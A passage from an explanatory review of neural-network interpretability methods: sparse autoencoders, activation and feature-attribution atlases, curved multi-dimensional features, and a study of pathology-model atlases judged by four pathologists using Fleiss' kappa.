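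The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons. Neuron 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves at two very different angles, split mainly into one feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier sparsity penalty. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and the maximum activations of the single-curve features rose. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the features a researcher finds depend partly on the choice of λ.

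To save computation, Gorton had trained the mixed3b autoencoder on only one of the module's branches, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. But in a later autoencoder for the whole layer, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in that branch, and many features seemed to be spread across several. The curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the main result holds, but the original autoencoder must have missed other features.

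Gorton called the paper a very early report and presented examples instead of a systematic evaluation. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work and described displaying all the features at once as an important next step.

### A map of what excites and inhibits one feature

Another way to keep features separate is to make an atlas for just one of them. In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images*, Chris Hamblin and three colleagues did this to study inhibition, the way a network stops a feature from firing for the wrong images. A banana detector, for example, shouldn't fire for a duck's bill.

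The network turns every negative sum into zero, so how negative the sum was makes no difference to later layers. This limits what we can learn from the obvious approach of looking at the images that inhibit a feature most. In the later layers of InceptionV1, those images also seemed unrelated to the ones that excite the feature most. In an experiment, people could learn to predict one from the other in the first layer but not in later layers.

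Hamblin's team therefore looked for images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. They used activation times gradient to estimate how much each activation in the preceding layer raised or lowered the feature, but kept the individual results instead of adding them up. If a blank wall contributes (0, 0) to a banana detector through two channels and a duck's bill contributes (5, −5), both totals are zero. Only the bill would activate the detector if the inhibition were missing, so it shows what the inhibition is for.

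The Feature Attribution Atlas is a map of these lists of contributions. The program starts with 100,000 ImageNet training images and keeps the 10,000 whose lists, treated as vectors, have the largest magnitude. This removes images that have little effect on the feature in either direction. The program then follows the same steps as for an ordinary atlas, except that it ignores the signs when it draws each average, so one picture can show both what excites the feature and what inhibits it.

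This atlas groups images by how the preceding layer's detections affect one feature, whereas an ordinary atlas of that layer would group them by the detections themselves. Hamblin's team applied it to channel 9 of mixed3b and found regions where the channel receives both excitation and inhibition. The inhibition keeps the channel's response moderate there. This is a more plausible reason for the negative weights than suppressing the response to broad, smooth patterns, as a picture optimized to inhibit the channel suggested. Responding very negatively to a smooth patch would serve no purpose.

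The map can mislead when features share neurons. An irrelevant feature might excite the target through one shared neuron and inhibit it through another, which would look just like the duck's bill on the map. Hamblin's team reproduced this in small networks that computed the absolute values of six inputs. With 12 inner neurons, each input affected only its own output, but with fewer, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs.

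InceptionV1 showed signs of the same problem. In its deeper layers, many of the 20 random channels tested per layer often shared the same top contributing images, although different images excited those channels most. A Feature Attribution Atlas should therefore be more reliable for an early layer like mixed3b. The team expected that explaining inhibition clearly in deep layers would first require a way to separate the features.

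### Maps of learned features

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues, who included Carter and Olah from the atlas team, trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The largest had about 34 million features. In each autoencoder, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

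A dictionary of features allows a new kind of map, in which each dot is one feature's direction instead of an average of activations. Anthropic made maps like this for parts of Claude's dictionary, such as the area around the Golden Gate Bridge feature. According to Anthropic, that feature's neighbors include features for Alcatraz Island, the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, a film set in San Francisco. Near a feature for inner conflict are features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances and the phrase "catch-22". The distances depend on which neurons the features involve, so the arrangement comes from the model and not from categories a person chose.

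In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a map of this kind for the vision transformer DINOv2. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features, eight of which were active for an average image patch, and placed the features on a plane with UMAP. They then colored the map by how much each feature contributed to a task. The features that mattered for classifying images were spread widely, while those for outlining objects and estimating depth occupied smaller areas. Some of the features used in classification fire everywhere except on the object, which a dot and a short label would convey poorly.

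Neighboring dots have similar directions, but their features don't necessarily fire together. In DINOv2's dictionary, the correlation between how similar two features are and how often they occur together was only 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. Lines drawn between the features that most often fire together formed a tangle across the map. An activation atlas shows which things occur together at one position without separating them, while a map of features separates them but loses that information.

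A map based on similarity of direction may also put related features far apart. The DINOv2 dictionary contains pairs of features that point in nearly opposite directions but seem to be two ends of one quality, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts.

The names on such maps also need to be interpreted carefully. Nearly all of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations occur on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones occur on references to similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* goes further, arguing that most of the time the feature activates, the text is irrelevant to the bridge. If so, the name describes only the feature's strongest activations. Similarly, people in Zimmermann's experiment could recognize a neuron's strongest responses but not its ordinary ones.

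The largest dictionary also lacks features for many things the model has learned. About 65% of its features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so they probably represent nothing useful. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah noted that the dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighborhoods but not for the small coffee shops there, which Claude had also learned about. He estimated that there could be at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contained, most of them very rare. A dictionary may never learn such rare patterns, and an atlas loses them by averaging them with common ones.

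### The case for straight directions

Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that each feature is a direction, with activations lying further along it when the feature is stronger. Templeton and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis, and the best evidence for it is that the method works. Many of Claude's features responded to the same idea in several languages, and some responded to images even though the autoencoders were trained only on text. Changing a feature's activation also changed the model's behavior in related ways.

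The curve detectors show why this account may be incomplete. As a curve rotates, its angle changes continuously and eventually returns to its starting value. A layer could represent the angle θ as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). A sparse autoencoder can only add its features, not subtract them, so it may cover the circle with many features, each responding to a narrow range of angles. Two directions would be enough to describe the whole circle if their coefficients could be negative.

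Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how autoencoders handle such shapes, which they call manifolds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for days of the week, temperatures and colors formed curved patterns. When they moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, which is good evidence that the model uses the shape.

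An autoencoder can represent a shape such as a circle with a few features active together, or with many features that each cover a small part. Bhalla and colleagues found that in practice autoencoders often mix the two in a confusing way, with redundant features that overlap. This could explain why two autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different features, since there are many equally good ways to divide a circle into slices.

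Bhalla and colleagues don't regard this as a refutation of sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder rebuilds the activations well, it must have preserved their shape, even if no single feature reveals it. In artificial data, they recovered the shapes by finding features whose activity was strongly related. They wrote that their use of "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has established that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

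### Features with several dimensions

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) changed the autoencoder to look for such shapes directly. Their method groups the directions into blocks and limits how many blocks, rather than how many directions, can be active. Suppose three blocks have the coordinates (3, −4), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and only one can stay active. Their lengths are 5, about 1.4 and 2, so the autoencoder keeps both coordinates of the first block and sets the other two blocks to zero. A block's length shows how strongly a concept is present, and its coordinates show which version.

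In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun first tested the block method on artificial activations made by adding points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. The method accounted for 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape's contribution. An ordinary sparse autoencoder accounted for about 53%, even though it could use its best several directions for each shape, rather than just one. But the team had built the data to match the block method's assumptions, so the test shows that the method works if activations are sums of such shapes, without showing that real activations have this structure.

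The team compared how many bits each method needs to describe an activation in a real network, DINOv3, to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits partly because they make it shorter to specify which features are active. Choosing one of eight blocks takes 3 bits, but choosing any two of 16 separate directions takes about 6.9. The total also includes the coordinates and the remaining error, so using blocks doesn't guarantee a smaller total. Blocks still needed fewer bits than ordinary autoencoders in every setting shown for one version of the method, and blocks of two to four dimensions were best.

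When the team allowed 16 dimensions per block, the blocks effectively used about three on average. This suggests that many of DINOv3's visual concepts have more than one dimension. The result is weaker evidence for the company's statement that most of them do, because the method doesn't penalize a block for using an extra dimension. A block could also contain several separate features that occur together.

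The curve detectors are a clearer case. A single block in InceptionV1 stayed active for curves at every angle, so the neurons and Gorton's features both appear to be slices of one continuous shape. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's coordinates traced a closed loop. The team divided this motion into simple rotations:

| Turns per full rotation of the curve | Share of the block's variation | What stays the same |
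|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | Nothing before a full turn |
| 2 | 18% | A curve rotated by 180° |
| 3 | 12% | A curve rotated by 120° |

The second row may explain an old observation that some curve-related neurons respond both to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. A list of separate detectors would not have suggested this explanation. Enough rotations of this kind can describe any closed loop, so the team checked the result against a random baseline, which looked very different. They did not move activations along the loop in InceptionV1, so the result describes the network's activations but does not show how later layers use them.

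The team did intervene in SDXL, a network that generates images from text. They found a block for pretzels and set it to different values that the network had produced before, which changed the twists and knots of the generated pretzels. Similar experiments changed a hat's brim and crown, or the milk pattern in a cup of coffee. The evidence consists of selected images, but the network generated them with the block changed, so these experiments test what a position in the block does.

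### Where the two sides disagree

Goodfire describes the evidence for curved structure in neural networks as "abundant and undeniable". That seems fair as a claim that such shapes exist, but it doesn't settle whether straight directions are the wrong unit. Olah had already argued in 2024 that "linear" should mean that different features add together and that a stronger feature is a longer version of the same vector. A curved feature can meet both conditions. Each point on the curve then has its own ray from zero, and the feature is a continuous family of directions.

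This is close to the block method, where length gives a feature's strength and direction gives its version. Olah also suggested a way to tell a continuous feature from several separate ones that occur together. If a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, a continuous feature is the more natural description. Goodfire accepts that groups of ordinary autoencoder features can still reveal curved shapes. On this question, the two sides differ mostly about which description is more concise.

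*Into the Rabbit Hull* proposes that the activation for each image patch is a sum of weighted averages of landmarks, which is less compatible with straight directions. One average might place the patch among animals, near a landmark for "rabbit", while another places it among colors, near "brown". The attention step in a transformer also computes weighted averages and adds them. A weighted average can't go beyond its landmarks, so each concept occupies a bounded region. If we pushed an activation far enough in the "rabbit" direction, it would pass the landmark and become less like a rabbit, whereas under Olah's definition it would only become a stronger version of the same thing.

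Fel and colleagues call their results compatible evidence, not proof. In DINOv2, straight lines between the activations of two patches quickly left the area where real activations lie, whereas paths through neighboring activations stayed close to it. Those paths were almost guaranteed to stay close, because they go from one real activation to the next. In another test, ten landmarks were enough to rebuild an image's activations more accurately than the sparse autoencoder did, but each image had its own landmarks, while the autoencoder had to use the same dictionary for all images. A more direct test would be to measure whether the "rabbit" effect rises and then falls as we push an activation further.

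### Whether activation space is a surface after all

Carter's team described the atlas as a manifold and traced curved paths across it. Work on curved features partly returns to this idea. In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found a block that runs from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets. They chose points along paths through its activations and used MACO to draw a feature visualization for each. The pictures, shown beside real image patches from the same places, change gradually from one vegetable to the other. The result closely resembles a small activation atlas of one concept instead of a whole layer. If that concept has only about three dimensions, flattening it also loses much less information than flattening 512 dimensions.

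A single map of a whole layer is still impractical when features vary continuously. Suppose a layer contains three circles, for the angle of a curve, the hue of a color and the direction of the light. Each circle needs one coordinate, so their sum needs three. If we distinguished ten positions on each circle, a single map would have to cover 1,000 combinations, while three separate maps would need only 30 entries in total. The atlas was already incomplete because it missed mixtures of on-or-off features, and continuous features can be mixed in even more ways.

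There may also be more than one correct set of small maps. *Into the Rabbit Hull* includes a proof that when activations are sums of bounded regions, the sum generally doesn't determine the regions. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles but also of three line segments, so someone who sees only the hexagon can't know which shapes produced it. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to identify the regions, since a layer's own activations may not contain enough information.

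Separate curved features could still help test the smooth paths on the original atlas, such as the mixed4c path from a single person to a crowd. If a single block contained the whole path, and moving an activation along it gradually changed the scores of related classes, the evidence for that path would be much stronger.

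## Atlases of a pathology model, judged by four pathologists

Only the people who made the InceptionV1 atlas judged it. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) used a stricter procedure in *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*. They made atlases of UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of human tissue, and asked four pathologists to label the atlas cells. The preprint, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, came out in March 2026, and the journal published the study in September. The preprint gives more of the numbers and draws a stronger conclusion from them.

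Gustav's team left the weights of UNI, a foundation model, unchanged and trained four classifiers, each a final step that turns UNI's output into class scores. One distinguishes nine kinds of tissue, including fat, mucus, smooth muscle and tumor, on slides from colorectal cancer patients. The other three distinguish cancers, using images from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumor data unrelated to activation atlases.

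- TCGA-5 contains sarcoma, a lymphoma, melanoma, and adenocarcinomas of the colon and rectum. (An adenocarcinoma is a cancer of gland-forming tissue.)
- TCGA-8 contains the same colon and rectal cancers, two kidney cancers, two lung cancers, breast cancer and prostate cancer.
- TCGA-11 combines the two sets.

### What changed from the 2019 recipe

Carter and colleagues sampled one random position from each photograph. Gustav's team instead used UNI's class token, an extra token that isn't tied to any part of the image and collects information from the other tokens layer by layer. The classifier uses it at the end. Each point on the map stands for a whole tissue image, about a tenth of a millimeter wide. This makes the atlas's cells easier to label, because every activation comes from an image with a known class. But the atlas can't separate what the network detects in different parts of an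 image, as the 2019 atlas did with windows and water.

The team arranged the activations with t-SNE because they wanted to see gradual transitions. They had also tried UMAP, but it produced compact clusters with large gaps. The grid was 10 by 10 for the tissue types and 20 by 20 for the cancers. As in 2019, they averaged the activations in each grid cell. They also recorded which classes those activations came from, so a reader can check whether a grid cell mixes several kinds of tissue.

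The program draws each cell by feature inversion, which minimizes the squared distance between the new image's activation and the cell's average. Unlike the 2019 objective, this one rewards matching the average's strength as well as its direction. With a target of (1, 0), the old objective scored the activation (6, 1) far higher than (0.1, 0). Their squared distances from the target are 26 and 0.81, so the weak response scores better under the new objective. The picture therefore matches the average more closely, but it also depends more on the average being a good summary of the cell. If a cell contains dissimilar activations, the program optimizes the image toward their weak, mixed average.

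Each picture took 8,192 optimization steps, compared with 512 in Carter's notebook.

To choose a layer, the team made atlases of the tissue types for all 24 layers and inspected them. Early layers showed simple patterns and hardly separated the tissues, while late layers showed more detail but seemed fragmented. The team chose layer 14 as a compromise, then used it for the cancers too.

### Measuring agreement with Fleiss' kappa

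The four pathologists, one of them board-certified, labeled real tissue images, atlas cells and class visualizations, which are pictures optimized to raise one class's logit. They saw the images in random order, without the reference labels, and either chose one class for each image or marked it as uncertain. The blinding matters because the people who interpreted the pictures were among the paper's authors.

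Fleiss' kappa measures how much more often the raters agreed than they would have by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of raters who gave the same label, averaged over all images. Pₑ is the agreement we would expect if raters picked labels at random but used each one as often as they actually did. It equals the sum of the squares of each label's overall share. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

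Suppose that four pathologists label three cells:

| Cell | Labels | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fat, fat, fat, fat | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | Muscle, muscle, muscle, stroma | 3 of 6 |
| 3 | Muscle, muscle, stroma, stroma | 2 of 6 |

The average agreement P is 0.61. Fat makes up 4 of the 12 labels, muscle 5 and stroma 3, so Pₑ is 0.11 + 0.17 + 0.06, or about 0.35. Kappa is then (0.61 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or 0.40.

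Kappa depends on how common each label is, which makes it risky to compare across sets. If raters agree 80% of the time and use four labels equally often, kappa is 0.73. If they agree just as often but one label accounts for 80% of the answers and the other three split the rest evenly, kappa is 0.42.

### What the pathologists agreed on

For the nine tissue types, kappa was 0.75 on real images, 0.58 on atlas cells and 0.31 on class visualizations. Fat, lymphocytes, normal colon lining and tumor were still fairly recognizable in the class visualizations. The pathologists had more trouble telling muscle from stroma, the connective tissue around a tumor. Both contain long, thin cells and take up the same pink stain.

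Atlas cells probably did better than class visualizations because their targets come from ordinary images rather than from an extreme. The two kinds of picture also differ in layer and objective, so the study doesn't isolate the cause.

For the cancers, the team calculated agreement on the atlas cells twice, once with each cancer as its own label and once with the adenocarcinomas merged into one.

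| Set | Separate cancers | κ | Labels after merging | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA-5 | 5 | 0.59 | 4 | 0.82 |
| TCGA-8 | 8 | Shown only in a chart | 4 | 0.30 |
| TCGA-11 | 11 | 0.11 | 7 | 0.37 |

The preprint's abstract contrasts a kappa of 0.82 for coarse groups with 0.11 for subclasses, but the two figures also come from different sets of cancers. Splitting the labels within TCGA-5 lowers kappa by 0.23, while moving from TCGA-5 to TCGA-11 with coarse labels lowers it by 0.45. So the choice of cancers seems to matter more than the fineness of the labels.

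The number of labels doesn't explain the pattern either. TCGA-5 and TCGA-8 both have four coarse labels, but their kappas are 0.82 and 0.30. Part of that gap may come from kappa's correction for chance agreement. The coarse labels group five of the eight cancers in TCGA-8 as "adenocarcinoma", and a label that common raises the agreement expected by chance.

The 0.11 is also less certain than it looks. Gustav and colleagues warn that a subclass kappa was calculated from fewer than half of the atlas cells, because they had to leave out every cell that any pathologist marked as uncertain. This warning may well apply to TCGA-11, because Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle missing labels, was 0.24 there, while the two measures differed by at most 0.03 in the other sets with published figures.

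### Labels computed from attribution

Gustav's team also labeled the cells automatically. One method, which Carter's team had used, multiplied activation by gradient and averaged the result over the activations in a cell. For tissue types, these labels agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with each other. They also gave each tissue about the same share of the map. For cancers, agreement on coarse labels was generally still within the range seen among the pathologists, but it was worse for subclasses.

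This is the study's best evidence that the pictures are faithful to the activations. The attribution comes from the activations, not the pictures, while the pathologists saw only the pictures. If the pictures had little to do with the activations, we would not expect the two sets of labels to match. But the match is evidence only that the pictures show the right class, not that they show the features the classifier uses. A pathologist might recognize fat by its large empty spaces while the classifier relies on its pale color, and both would label the cell "fat".

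The other automatic methods did worse or were less consistent. Two measure how similar a picture looks to real images of each class, and their results depended on the set of classes and on the network that supplied the features. A third, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a picture's features lie from each class's average, adjusted for how much that class varies. It agreed with the pathologists barely more than chance would and assigned almost everything to a few classes. The team suspected it failed because it assumes each class's features form a single bell-shaped cloud.

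### Whether the blur is medical

The atlases looked less clearly divided for the sets in which pathologists also agreed less about real images. The preprint concludes that this ambiguity reflects real medical complexity "rather than visualization artifacts". The journal version drops that phrase and says only that the two vary together, although its closing paragraph still says the method reflects intrinsic complexity.

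Colon and rectal cancer provide the strongest support for the original conclusion. They are the only two labels that merge in TCGA-5, and merging them raised kappa from 0.59 to 0.82. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, found highly similar patterns for these two cancers in Virchow2, a different pathology model, and noted that doctors often classify them together. The classifier apparently confuses them too. It got 82% of the TCGA-5 images right. If the five classes were equally common and it made no mistakes on the other three, it was right about colon and rectum only 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing between the two.

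Medical ambiguity explains the results for tissue types less well. Kappa fell from 0.75 on real images to 0.58 on atlas cells, although the pathologists and the nine labels were the same. The real images already had that ambiguity, so the drop must have another source, such as the averaging or the optimized pictures.

The larger sets raise a similar problem. The classifier for TCGA-11 was right 86% of the time. If it got only 55% of the colon and rectal images right, it got about 93% of the others right, again assuming equally common classes. Yet the pathologists' kappa on the atlas was only 0.37 with all the adenocarcinomas merged. The two kidney cancers, which remain separate labels in that analysis, had distinct patterns in Kim's study, though Kim's team averaged over the tumor regions of whole slides, which may be easier to tell apart than single small images. UNI therefore seems to separate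 these cancers much better than the atlas pictures do.

One possible reason is that the classifier uses the last layer, while the atlas shows layer 14, which the team chose by looking at tissue types. Distinctions between cancers may form after layer 14. The preprint reports that pictures from later layers were more detailed and more similar to real images, so an atlas of a later layer might also have been easier to label. The classifier could also be using something pathologists ignore, such as staining differences between hospitals. The team did not standardize the colors of the cancer images for this experiment.

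The comparison also has a problem, because the same four pathologists labeled both the real images and the synthetic pictures. A pathologist who can't tell two cancers apart in real tissue won't tell them apart in a synthetic picture, even if the network separates them perfectly. Agreement among the pathologists on the two sets would therefore be correlated whatever the network represents.

Two checks could separate these explanations. Pathologists could label real images from each atlas cell alongside its picture. If they agreed on the real images but not on the picture, the problem would be the picture. Researchers could also train a simple classifier on the layer 14 activations to measure, without involving pictures or people, how well that layer separates the cancers.

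### The limits the team gives

Gustav's team describe agreement as a measure of consistent interpretation. They recommend the atlases for auditing a model, since an expert might notice, for example, that part of a map shows staining differences instead of anatomy. They do not recommend them as evidence of clinical correctness or claim that they explain how the classifier reaches its answers.

The team also lists several limits. They studied one foundation model with frozen weights, and further training could reorganize its layers. To save computation, they made the pictures for each task from a single trained classifier. The statistics apply only to these four pathologists. Because t-SNE is sensitive to its settings, the team uses the distances and boundaries on the map for exploration, not as measurements. This sensitivity further weakens the claim about blurred regions, since the team preferred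 t-SNE to UMAP partly because it showed less separation.

### Atlases with tests of what the model uses

Four pathologists can agree on what a picture shows even if the classifier doesn't use that information. Some other projects from 2026 changed the network's activations to find out what affected its output.

*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026), which covers two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, comes closest to an activation atlas. For each network, the researchers used 16 correctly classified photographs of birds. At four depths, they selected groups of 1, 4, 8 and 16 channels that most raised or lowered the predicted class's score relative to its rivals. They drew a picture of each group by feature inversion, then separately altered the group inside the network and measured the change in the network's decision. They did the same with random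 groups and with groups that were about as active as the selected ones. Altering the selected groups affected the decision. According to the paper, this evidence comes from altering the network, not from the pictures, and not everything visible in a picture has a single meaning.

Two pathology projects used sparse autoencoders instead of averaged activations. Kim and colleagues trained one on more than 120 million tissue images from 32 types of cancer. They call the result a concept atlas, though it is a dictionary of features and not a map of pictures. Two board-certified pathologists named features by looking at the real images that activated each one most strongly. For subtler features, they also looked at synthetic images in which the feature gradually became stronger.

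Kim's team then tested the features on a classifier that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. For images it had classified as tumor, switching off the five most influential features changed the answer to "normal" more than 80% of the time.

In another experiment, they trained a tumor classifier on misleading data, in which tissue folds appeared with normal samples. When folds appeared with tumors instead, the classifier found only 61% of the tumors. Switching off five features for folds raised this to 95% without retraining. This is convincing evidence that the features represent folds, but the team had planted the flaw and knew what to look for. Sensitivity alone doesn't show whether the corrected classifier raised more false alarms.

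With the dictionary, Kim's team also found a possible new link in lung cancer between mutations in the gene EGFR and cells that bulge into the spaces inside glands. A classifier that predicts these mutations from images relied on two features for such cells. Across 530 patients, the feature more closely related to the mutation had a correlation of 0.33 with it, which accounts for about 11% of the variation. The team says the link needs confirmation in other patients.

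Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) ran a more controlled test on prostate cancer in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*. Pathologists grade this cancer by the shape of its glands, using patterns numbered 3 to 5. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from UNI2-h, a successor to UNI, then adjusted it to match outlines that pathologists had drawn. This gave names to 69 of its 2,048 features. A second network used all the features to grade the tissue.

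When the team removed the named features for a pattern, the grading network predicted that pattern 49% to 98% less often. For each pattern, they also tried removing 20 random sets of unnamed features, matched in number and activity, and none had as large an effect, so the drop depended on which features were removed. This shows that the grading network uses the named features, but not that UNI2-h had organized tissue this way on its own, because the team had trained the features to match the pathologists' outlines.

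A feature can also matter to a model without representing a true fact about biology. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) made dictionaries of 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. About half of the Geneformer features and a third of the scGPT features matched entries in databases of known biology, such as genes that work together in cell division. Switching off a feature in Geneformer typically disturbed the model's output for the matching genes more than twice as much as for other genes, so the model uses these features.

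Kendiukhov then tested whether Geneformer had learned which genes control which others, using experiments in which biologists had suppressed individual genes in real cells. Kendiukhov examined 48 transcription factors, which are proteins that turn other genes on or off, but the features' response was specific to the genes the factor controls in only three cases. Training the autoencoder on cells from several tissues raised this to five. The features were recognizable and affected the model's output, but they mostly represented which genes are active together, not which genes control others.
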